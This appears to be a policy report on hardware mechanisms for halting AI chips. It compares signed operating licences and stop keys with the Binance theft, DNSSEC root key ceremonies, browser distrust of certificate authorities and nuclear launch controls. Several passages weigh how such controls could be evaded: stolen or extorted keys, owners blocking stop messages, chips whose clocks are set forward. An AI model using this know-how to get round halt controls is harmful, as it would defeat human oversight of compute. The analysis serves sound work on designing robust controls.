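In October 2026, attackers stole an estimated $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, which gave the attackers access to a system that could submit withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Binance $6.3 Billion Crypto Heist* reports that Binance later identified other points of entry, and that the analysis company TRM Labs said the attackers had compromised the signing infrastructure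 and bypassed the approval checks. According to TRM in ITWeb's *Binance hit by $6.3bn crypto-currency hack*, the attack took about 20 minutes, but preparations had begun at least 36 hours earlier.

These accounts are preliminary, but the case is directly relevant to operating licences. An intruder who could submit requests to the machines that sign licences automatically would get valid ones without touching the key. Companies that issue digital currencies froze about half of what Binance lost, but nobody could recall a licence once a chip had loaded it.

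### What a thief could do with a halt key

Someone who stole a licence key would have good reason to keep quiet, because he could use it to run a smuggled cluster or sell licences to others. Honest owners would notice nothing because their renewals would still arrive. The State Department detected Storm-0558's intrusion because mail servers record who opens a mailbox. Chips in an isolated building send no such record, so the keyholders might discover the theft only when they ordered a halt and some chips kept running.

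According to the Board, Google defends its logins by recording every pass it issues, so that it can reject any that isn't on the list. A chip without a network connection can't check a list, but an inspector could. If the keyholders recorded every licence they signed, an inspector could compare a running chip's latest licence with the record. A licence missing from the record would expose the theft, but only if someone found the chip.

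If a thief published the key, as the extortionists who targeted MSI did, anyone could license any chip that trusted it. A halt would then stop only the chips whose owners chose to obey.

The theft of a stop key would become apparent the first time the thief used it. The keyholders could sign a restart order, if the design has one, but the thief could stop the chips again or demand money not to. MSI's extortionists asked for $4 million for its files, and a threat to stop one model of chip at every cloud company that used it would be worth far more. The operators' simplest protection would be to block all incoming stop messages, as a hostile owner would, so a single theft could persuade law-abiding operators to disable the halt mechanism.

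Petrie warns that destroying the licence key and every backup would stop the chips for good. If each accelerator cost $30,000, losing a million of them would cost $30 billion, not counting the services that ran on them. An extortionist could instead encrypt every copy of the key and demand payment for the password before the licences expired. Losing a stop key is much less serious in the short run, because the chips keep working.

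Besides encrypted backups, Petrie recommends certified HSMs and strict physical access controls wherever the keys are kept. A thief can't use an encrypted backup unless he also gets the key that decrypts it. Somebody has to store that key too, and if it is lost, the owners can't use the backups either.

### Separate keys for separate chips

Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would make it more likely that a theft frees some chips from control, but much less likely that thefts free all of them. Suppose a million chips share a single key that has a 1% chance of being stolen during their working life. If the chips came in 100 batches with independent keys and the same risk for each, the chance that a thief would get at least one key would be about 63%. The expected number of chips freed from control is 10,000 either way.

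That trade-off is worthwhile if the danger rises steeply with cluster size. Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a threshold that one batch in this example would just reach. For destroyed keys, the trade-off is harder on owners because it raises the chance that some of them will lose their chips for good.

The calculation depends on thefts being independent, but MSI had separate keys for dozens of products and lost them together. With 100 batches and a 5-of-7 scheme, there would be 700 key shares. If seven keyholders each kept 100 shares in one device, a thief who opened five devices would have the keys for every batch. Keeping groups of batches separate would require different devices, and preferably different people, for each group.

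Manufacturers may also undo the separation by reusing keys. Binarly found the same Boot Guard key, leaked with Lenovo files in 2022, in devices from both Intel and Supermicro. If the public key is hardwired, giving each batch its own key would also require at least one new photomask per batch, the stencil that factories use to print a chip's layers.

### What signing devices can and can't do

A hardware security module would have prevented the leaks at MSI and Clevo if the keys had never existed outside it. Matrosov and Pagani recommend such devices, as does the Board, although the Board accepts that conventional ones may not handle some very large systems. A system that licenses a million chips could be one of these, because it would need thousands of signatures every second.

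But an HSM signs whatever an authorised computer sends it, so it wouldn't stop an intruder like the one at Binance. The keyholders could limit the damage by programming the HSM to stop signing when requests exceed the normal rate. An intruder who kept to the normal rate could still license a few thousand extra chips unnoticed, unless the HSM also checked each request against a register of chips and owners.

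Bybit's signers needed a trustworthy view of what they were signing. A halt body could give each signer a device that decodes the message on its own and displays details such as the chip model, serial numbers and end date in plain words. This is easier for a stop message than for a cryptocurrency transaction, because designers could keep the format short and ban anything the device can't display. Signers should also hear the reason for the halt through another channel, such as a call to a number they already know. Licences are harder, because a signer can't learn anything from reading a security block's random number.

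The displays would also need protection. Protos reported that a spyware scandal at Ledger, which makes signing devices, and a flaw in how a rival's product generated keys together caused more than $200 million in losses in 2026. If keyholders bought devices from different manufacturers, their keys would be less likely to be compromised at the same time.

The people with access to the keys may be the hardest part to secure. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and budgets of up to $1 billion in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models. Halt keys would attract the same attackers. Under the draft, staff would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and critical operations would need two people's approval. The draft doesn't settle whether a private organisation can vet its staff well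 enough without a government's help. If it can't, a company or an independent treaty body that wanted to hold halt keys would have to let some government investigate its keyholders.

### Replacing a key that is fixed in silicon

Designers could build several public keys and a set of fuses into a chip so that it could stop accepting a stolen key. If a thief stole the first key, the keyholders would send a signed message telling the chip to blow that key's fuse and switch to the next key. Some of NXP's processors for cars and industrial equipment already handle their firmware keys this way. A separate recovery key would have to sign the message, since a thief could otherwise use the stolen key to retire the good ones. The keyholders would rarely need the recovery key, so they could keep it offline.

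This works well against a stolen stop key, because owners would quickly install a message that protected them from false halts, but it fails against a stolen licence key, because a smuggler would not install a message that cancelled his free licences.

A chip could retire licence keys automatically. One of Petrie's variants counts licences by permanently writing one bit of memory for each, and about 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years. A designer could adapt this so that the chip accepted the first key for 365 licences, the second for the next 365, and so on. A thief with one of the five keys could then run each chip for at most a year's worth of licences, instead of the rest of its life. This would build the Board's advice to replace keys automatically into the chip, so nobody could suspend the replacement as Microsoft did.

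This protection would require the keyholders to create all five keys before the factory made the chips, then guard the last one for four years before using it. If they lost any of them, every chip would stop for good on reaching that key's turn. Petrie also notes that writing the bits needs an external high-voltage supply, which an attacker might disable, so a block that couldn't record a licence would have to refuse it. An ordinary electrical fault that prevented recording would then cause a small false halt.

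## Key ceremonies and withdrawal of trust on the internet

Nobody has reported misuse of the key at the top of the internet's domain name system since it came into use in July 2010, although thieves have taken keys from Microsoft and MSI. Its custodians use it only at scripted, filmed meetings called key ceremonies. Website certificates have no master key, and each browser maker decides separately to stop trusting a careless issuer. A body with the authority to halt AI chips could adopt practices from either system.

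### What the root key does

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a numeric address. A server called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, looks the name up. It starts from the root zone, a list of who runs .org, .uk and the other top-level domains. A forged answer could send users to a false site, so DNS operators sign their lists.

Two organisations sign at the root of the domain name system. Verisign, an American company, signs the list of top-level domains every day with its own key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, holds the root key, which signs only the set of public keys that resolvers should accept, including Verisign's. The affiliate also performs the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

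Resolvers store the public half of the root key, much as a chip would store the public key for a halt. Each signature from the root key lasts at most 21 days, which makes this the closest working system to the operating licences that Petrie proposes. If the operator stopped signing, resolvers that check signatures would soon reject answers for every domain, and their users would lose most of the internet.

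### A ceremony, step by step

ICANN has two secure sites, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and one in El Segundo, California, where staff met for the August 2026 ceremony pictured in *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026). Each site has seven volunteer crypto officers, who don't work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use the root zone key-signing key: an administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three of the site's crypto officers.

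A routine ceremony takes place once a quarter:

1. Verisign sends a file with the public keys it will use in the next quarter. Staff check the file's hash (a short fingerprint) with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call. They carry the file to the signing computer on removable media, because that computer has no network connection.
2. The administrator and the witness open the safe room together. One safe controller opens the safe with the HSMs, and the other opens the safe with the deposit boxes.
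3. Three crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes with metal keys they have brought from home. Each box contains smart cards in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
4. The officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN. The HSM can then sign.
5. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Since each signature lasts 21 days, the slots overlap.
6. The officers switch off the HSM, preferably with cards that nobody used to switch it on. The administrator copies the logs onto at least two portable media, and the equipment goes back into the safes.

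Participants follow a written script while cameras record them, and ICANN streams the ceremony. IANA later publishes the script, logs and photographs. Outside accountants audit the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception.

The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* listed the next one for 12 November 2026, 50 days before the first signature was due.

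Seven other volunteers, the recovery key shareholders, protect against the loss of every HSM. The operator keeps encrypted copies of the root key, and any five of the seven can rebuild the key that decrypts them. The shareholders store their cards far apart, in places they choose themselves. Routine use of the root key needs three people from a different group of seven. A halt body could separate routine use from recovery in the same way, so that the shares it rarely needs could be harder to collect.

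### How strong the quorum is

IANA assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest and puts the chance of a colluding group at less than one in a million. If people were dishonest independently of one another, there would be about a 0.38% chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers were dishonest. Each safe has two possible controllers, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75% per safe. Multiplying the probabilities for the officers and both safes gives about one in 28,000. Collusion would also require a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness, which brings the chance below one in a million if no more than three people are eligible for each post.

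But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for ICANN or its affiliate. A manager or an American court could instruct all of them at once, and the officers would then be the only remaining check.

The officers are also a weaker barrier than "three of seven" suggests, because they only hold keys to boxes that are kept in the operator's safe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open, on film, if the officers can't come and there is no time to reschedule. The officers make secret misuse difficult, but they can't prevent the operator from using the key openly. If halt keyholders are meant to be able to refuse, they would need to hold shares of the key themselves, as they would with a threshold signature.

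In 2008 the US Commerce Department asked the public how to sign the root of the domain name system. One option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the root key among several organisations. The department instead chose a single operator, whose two sites are both in the United States. Any country that relies on the root key therefore relies on American courts not to interfere with it. That has been acceptable for domain names, partly because the root key can only authenticate other keys. Governments would probably scrutinise a key more closely if it could stop their chips.

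### Delays, a broken lock and a pandemic

ICANN planned to change the DNS root key for the first time on 11 October 2017 but postponed the change two weeks beforehand, according to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017). Measurements, some from Verisign, suggested that too many resolvers had not yet picked up the new key and would have stopped working. ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018. It heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time, according to *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), a report by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

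Postponing the key change by a year did little harm because the old key was still safe. If the key had been stolen, the delay would have given the thief another year to use it. IANA's practice statement calls for replacing the key as required or after five years, but the first two keys each signed for about eight. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now gives three years as the target.

The day before a key ceremony due in El Segundo on 12 February 2020, staff discovered that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill it, and the ceremony took place four days late. The delay had no outside effect because Verisign didn't need the signatures until 1 April. If the safe had held the only means of signing an emergency halt, the failed lock could have delayed the halt by four days.

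The pandemic then kept the officers at home. IANA rewrote its disaster procedure on 7 April 2020 to allow a longer signing period. On 23 April a small crew held a ceremony in El Segundo while officers watched by video. Some officers had sent their deposit-box keys ahead by courier. The crew produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN described remote-only attendance as a temporary measure.

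The pandemic ceremony is good evidence that a quorum can still work when its members can't travel. However, three people handed their physical keys to the organisation they were supposed to check. They did so publicly and for a sound reason, but it still weakened the check. Axie DAO also had a sound reason when it weakened its own check by letting Sky Mavis sign on its behalf.

Equipment upgrades can also delay the replacement of a key. IANA created a new root key in April 2023 but abandoned it. ICANN explains that an upgrade to new HSMs required another key, which IANA generated in April 2024. Resolvers hadn't yet been told to trust the 2023 key, so abandoning it only delayed the replacement by about a year. If a chipmaker had already hardwired the matching public key into accelerators, the halt body would have had to keep the old HSMs working for as long as the chips lasted.

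### The key change of October 2026

IANA published the new key, KSK-2024, in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it, and ICANN then allowed another 20 months for adoption. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the key.

The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large outage. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so messages piled up. An ASUS router owner found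 that its firmware contained only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March.

The router's owner could at least switch off signature checking or wait for new firmware. An owner of Petrie's chips could do neither.

These months of preparation aren't available after a theft. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a committee of ICANN and affiliate staff decides whether to replace the key, and the operator must be able to publish a temporary one within 48 hours. The operator must then give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice before relying on the temporary key. For a lost key, this takes 32 days in total. Verisign always has signatures for at least 33 days when a ceremony takes place, so the margin can be as little as one day.

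A lost key also can't sign its own revocation, so resolver operators would have to install the replacement by hand. If a thief had the key, many resolvers would still trust it for about a month. The plan suits a service whose users mostly want to follow the operator, but a smuggler with a stolen licence key would not want to.

### Signing ahead of need

A ceremony is a good way to create a halt key, back it up, give its public half to a chip factory or replace it. These tasks can be scheduled in advance and benefit from witnesses. But a halt order is urgent, and publicity might warn the people it targets. Keyholders could get around this by signing the order at an earlier ceremony and storing it, much as the custodians of the DNS root key sign material in advance every quarter.

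Each stored root key signature approves particular public keys for particular dates, so a thief who stole the nine signatures for next quarter would gain nothing from them without Verisign's secret key. IANA still treats unpublished signatures as confidential. It normally allows none that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency it can sign further ahead, but it must hold back the extra signatures until they come within that limit.

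| Stored object | What it does for the keyholders | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key signatures | The domain name system keeps working if nobody can meet | Very little without Verisign's key |
| Operating licences that name a chip and a date | Chips keep running if nobody can meet | Keep the named chips running through a halt |
| A stop message | Anyone entitled to open the safe can halt the chips at once | Halt the chips |

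If the keyholders sign nine months of licences at one meeting and hand them all over, they give up the power to halt those chips for nine months. To keep a halt possible, they would have to keep the later batches in a safe and release each one when it falls due, as IANA does. The power to halt would then pass to whoever looked after the safe, who could leave it shut without asking the keyholders.

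Licences cannot be signed in advance in Petrie's main design, because each one is tied to a fresh nonce. Advance signing would work with the dated licences proposed for existing chips.

If four of seven keyholders sign a stop message in advance and store it in a safe, anyone who opens the safe can send it alone. The keyholders will also have approved the halt without knowing the reason for it. They could reduce the danger by limiting each message to one cluster and one short period. With 200 clusters and nine periods a quarter, that makes 1,800 messages, which a computer could sign in one ceremony. A thief who copied the stored messages could still halt every cluster they covered, but only until the quarter's messages expired.

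The expiry date works only if the chip's clock is accurate. Ceremony staff set their own clock by hand, to within three minutes. A hostile owner could set a chip's clock forward so that every stored stop message appeared out of date, whereas Petrie's blocks count operations and need no clock. Dated stop messages would therefore suit operators who intend to cooperate. Designers could also require a second, fresh signature from one official before the chip obeyed. A burglar would then need that official's key too, but the keyholders would also need it in an emergency.

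### Trust without a master key

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A certificate authority has signed the certificate after checking who controls the name. Dozens of companies and government bodies act as certificate authorities, and each can sign for almost any site. Browser and operating system makers, chiefly Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, each keep a list of the authorities they trust.

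A browser maker can stop trusting a certificate authority by removing it from its list of trusted authorities, or by setting a date after which the browser rejects new certificates from it, and then sending users an update. It doesn't need the authority's key, a court order or the agreement of other browser makers. Google, for example, can also block individual certificates by sending Chrome a list of them.

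In the summer of 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves at least 531 certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked some of the certificates and told nobody. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran, and investigators later found traces of about 300,000 internet addresses there. At the end of August, an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning he had seen in Chrome. About a day later, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft each announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

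The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates on its websites. It first persuaded Mozilla to keep trusting those certificates, but dropped the request a few days later when investigators reported how deep the intrusion went. At the government's request, Microsoft then delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace certificates. A government with its own chips to protect might ask for similar exemptions from a halt.

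**Symantec** was much bigger, with more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. In January 2017 a researcher reported that it had issued certificates for domain names whose owners hadn't requested them. Google and Symantec disagreed for months about how many were affected. Google then removed trust in stages, and Chrome rejected the last of Symantec's old certificates in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Mozilla delayed its final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

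In 2024 Entrust discovered that it had issued more than 26,000 certificates with a formal error, and it was slow to revoke them. In June Google cited years of compliance failures and announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. The cut-off eventually took effect on 11 November. Mozilla and Apple then set their own cut-off dates. In 2025 Google took similar action against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

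| Authority | Problem became known | Browsers' action took effect | Time between | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Late August 2011 (DigiNotar knew on 19 July) | From 29 August 2011 | About a day | Rejected |
| Symantec | January 2017 | October 2018 | 21 months | Rejected in stages |
| Entrust | March 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 8 months | Accepted until they expired |
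| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | During the year before Google's notice of 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 2 months from the notice | Accepted until they expired |
| eMudhra | October 2026 | Same day | About 3 hours | The flawed ones rejected |

Browser makers acted fastest where an attack was under way or anyone could forge a signature, and where few websites depended on the issuer. With Symantec, they spent most of 21 months letting its many customers move. Halting a widely used accelerator would involve both an urgent danger and many dependent users. A website can buy a new certificate from another authority in minutes, but a company whose chips have stopped can't replace them.

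### Deadlines that customers can't meet

Certificate authorities also have to revoke their own bad certificates. Under rules they agreed on with browser makers, they have 24 hours if, for example, someone has stolen the website's key or the authority can't rely on its check of who controls the domain name. For most other faults they have five days.

In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had skipped a small step in checking domain names for 83,267 certificates, so the 24-hour rule required it to revoke them. One customer, the payments company Alegeus, sued in federal court in Utah, and a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert gave customers with critical systems a few more days. The delay was harmless because there had been no attack. But the case shows how quickly a customer can get a court to delay an action due within hours, and a halt order would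 give many companies the same incentive to sue.

Revocation doesn't always reach the browser either, as with the stolen certificates that Stuxnet used. The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. Their maximum life fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 days in 2029. Authorities don't have to offer revocation for certificates that last a week or less. Long experience has thus led browser makers and authorities to the view Petrie started from, that an expiring permission is more dependable than a message cancelling one. They could shorten certificate lives because software now renews most certificates automatically, and a halt body would also need automatic renewal.

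In September 2026, attackers exploited a different weakness. They broke into the registries for the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and changed the records for Google and YouTube addresses there. The changed records passed the usual checks at two certificate authorities, which issued at least 12 certificates. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* reports that the first appeared on 22 September and that all had been revoked by 1 October. Google blocked them in Chrome, while users of other browsers depended on the revocation. Neither authority was removed from the list of trusted authorities, because neither had broken the rules. Someone could tamper in the same way with the list of chips that halt keyholders would rely on.

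### Who would do the browser makers' job for chips

For AI, the nearest equivalent to browser makers would be the companies that run data centers. Each could publish conditions for hosting customers and cut off any customer that broke them. Neither a thief nor a single government could cause a general halt by taking one key. A developer cut off by one cloud company might move to another, but Entrust's customers faced similar choices, and most browsers decided within months to stop trusting Entrust.

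Three things made that agreement possible, and AI lacks most of them. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so anyone can look for bad ones, and the rules are public too. Browser makers lose very little when an authority fails, whereas a cloud company that halted a customer's chips would cut off its own revenue, perhaps from its largest customer.

Browser makers are less independent of one another than their separate lists of trusted authorities suggest. Around two-thirds of web browsing goes through Chrome, so an authority that Google rejects loses most of its business whatever Mozilla decides. Cloud computing is less concentrated, but a few companies run most of it. Governments have also begun to limit browser makers' freedom. A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from providers that member states have approved. Browser makers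 may take precautions against a particular certificate if they have substantiated concerns, but they can no longer drop an approved provider just for failing their own rules.

Data centers could also withdraw trust from a body that orders halts. Their software could contain a list of bodies whose stop messages it accepts, and an operator could remove one that had issued a false halt, just as browsers removed DigiNotar. This would give halt bodies a strong reason to be careful. But an operator could also remove a body shortly before a justified halt, so the list would work only where operators wanted to be stopped in a real emergency.

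## What nuclear launch control shows about one-person and shared authority

Browser makers took 21 months to stop trusting Symantec, whereas the US military could fire its land-based nuclear missiles about five minutes after a president chose a war plan, partly because nobody else has to agree. Nuclear weapons also have coded locks that stop people holding a weapon from using it without permission. A hardware halt would need both a decision-maker and a lock, so the nuclear system is a useful comparison, though it differs from a halt in several important ways.

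### One person decides

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons comes from the constitutional role of commander in chief, according to the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

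Presidential control of nuclear use began as a restraint on generals. In July 1945 the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved a directive telling the air force to drop an atomic bomb on Japan, and more as soon as they were ready. Knight-Boyle (2025) thinks in *All the King's Weapons* that President Truman's small part in this planning was probably one reason he took control of nuclear use that August. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

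The main argument for it now is speed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. This timeline comes from Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*:

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's heat |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
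| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–17 | Radar confirms the attack while the president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
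| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president would have about seven minutes to think. Missiles from submarines close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, which could shorten the whole sequence. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said of the system, "It's not designed to debate the decision."

In one survey, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Ted Lieu has introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. He also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give one cabinet secretary a new power over AI systems. These positions are compatible, because a president who wants to strike first may have days to consult. Both sides of the debate over sole authority agree that a president under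 nuclear attack would have no time to ask Congress. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, notes that the time available could be minutes, hours or days.

The best argument for letting one person decide therefore applies only when the decision must be made within minutes. If a halt has to happen within hours, there is time to telephone several people, though not for a parliament to vote. The nuclear argument for one-person authority would be stronger if an AI system were copying itself to new data centers every few minutes.

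### Deciding, proving and unlocking

A nuclear order passes through three steps, and a different set of people or codes controls each one.

| Step | Nuclear launch | Hardware halt |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: who may decide? | The president | Whoever the law or treaty names |
| Authentication: is the order real? | The president gives a personal code; crews compare the order with codes of their own | Keyholders identify the decision-maker; the chip checks the signature |
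| Enablement: can the device act? | The order carries a code that unlocks the missiles | The chip stops on a signed message, or runs only with a licence |

The president's codes are on a card known as the "biscuit". They identify the president to the Pentagon but do not unlock any weapon. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. According to Knight-Boyle, after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from the trash. Reagan still had his authority without the card, but he would have found it harder to prove his identity.

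The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch Minuteman, the American land-based missile, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. The president decides whether to launch, but other people hold the keys. The launch crews' check shows that a message came through the proper channel, but it doesn't show that the president ordered it. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

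A chip's signature check has the same limitation, so the keyholders would have to confirm who gave the order before they signed.

Below the president, the military follows a two-person rule, which requires at least two cleared and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action by the other, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook. The rule checks the people who carry out an order, but not the person who gives it.

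It also depends on people following it. Blair (2015) writes that Minuteman crew members routinely slept on duty, leaving one person awake, and that the Air Force ignored this. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, wanted to officially let one crew member nap. To compensate, it took the enabling code out of the underground launch centers, so that crews would receive the code only with a launch order. A halt body whose staff worked in pairs should expect similar lapses, as Axie DAO's forgotten permission also suggests.

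### Where the coded locks came from

Around 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

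The lock that replaced the sentry is a permissive action link (PAL), a device that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands on 6 June 1962, and the order survives with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

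1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle.
4. Make the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop the first danger and would deter the third, but that the fourth needed more research. Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964, but it took until about 1976.

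Wiesner left open which level of command should hold the combinations. In an emergency, the government could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, making it as ready to use as if it had no lock. Similarly, a halt body that gave its keyholders' shares to one duty officer during a crisis would bypass its own quorum, because that officer could then act alone.

The first PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later ones had four digits so that two people could each know half. But someone who knew two digits had only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000, whereas one share in Shamir's scheme gives its holder no help in guessing the secret.

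Later electronic PALs took six-digit codes and limited the number of attempts. If the limit were five, for example, a thief would have a one in 200,000 chance of opening the lock. After too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself and a weapons plant has to rebuild it. On advanced models, trying to cut around the lock has the same effect, much as breaking into a flexHEG enclosure would disable the accelerator. A chip shouldn't limit attempts, because anyone could then stop it by sending a few bad signatures. It also doesn't need a limit, since guessing a valid signature is impractical.

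### The weapons without locks, and the eight zeros

American submarines carried missiles without PALs for decades. Thieves or allied troops were unlikely to capture a submarine, and the navy feared that a crew might never receive the unlock code in wartime. Launching took the cooperation of much of the crew. Since the late 1990s, crews have also needed a code from outside the submarine to launch.

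Britain gave more weight to the same fear, that an attack might destroy its government before anyone could send a code, so its Trident submarines reportedly don't need one to launch. Crews armed its WE.177 bombs, in service until 1998, with a key like a bicycle lock's. The Royal Navy had also objected to the suggestion that its senior officers might disobey orders.

A Minuteman crew had to enable its missiles before they would accept a launch command, and Blair says the code for this was 00000000 until 1977. He cites a 1973 manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and an old launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. But the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

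The disagreement may depend partly on whether zeros left on a switch count as a code. Blair's more important point is that the crews had everything they needed on site until the enabling code was removed. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which he quotes, supports this by describing the removal as a plan to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability".

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, adds that the Minuteman code was not a permissive action link (PAL). The code controlled the missile, while a PAL sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier. He thinks PALs were meant to keep control of weapons held by allies and to protect weapons from capture, not to guard against American launch officers. He isn't surprised that the code was all zeros, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a lock might block a legitimate launch. Keyholders for an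 AI chip halt who feared that a quorum would fail in an emergency might be tempted by a similar shortcut.

### Sharing and delegating

Russia appears to involve more people in a launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, called a Cheget, for communicating about a launch. Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to the president, and outside analysts disagree about whether he needs one of the others to confirm it. These analysts generally believe the General Staff controls the codes that unlock the weapons, so it might be able to block his order or launch without him.

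The arrangement failed in August 1991, when coup plotters held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea and cut off his communications. One of the plotters was the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had another of the three briefcases. For about three days, Gorbachev could neither order a launch nor forbid one, though he was the person entitled to decide. A coup could disrupt control of an AI chip halt in the same way if all the keyholders belonged to one government.

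Governments have also delegated the decision in advance, in case leaders cannot make it. Declassified papers show that President Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that let some commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Each British prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders, who would open them only if they concluded that the government had been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that leaders could activate in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch.

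Delegation, unlike succession, can create several decision-makers. When a president dies, the vice president alone takes over, but under Eisenhower's instructions several commanders could have decided separately, each with incomplete information. Delegation in advance makes most sense if doing nothing would be disastrous and the leader may be unreachable. A halt based on operating licences needs no such delegate, because the chips stop if nobody is left to renew them.

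### Always and never

American officials summarise the aim of launch control as "always/never", meaning that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes these two aims as opposed, because a safeguard against unauthorised use can also delay an authorised one. PALs give priority to preventing unauthorised use, while the British submarines give priority to being able to launch when ordered.

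A PAL and an operating licence both keep a device from working until permission arrives. A nuclear weapon is supposed to sit unused, so a stuck lock harms nobody unless there is a war. An accelerator works all day, so a stuck lock causes a false halt. The licence therefore favours "always" halting when a halt is ordered, while a stop message favours "never" halting without an order, because it does nothing if it fails to arrive.

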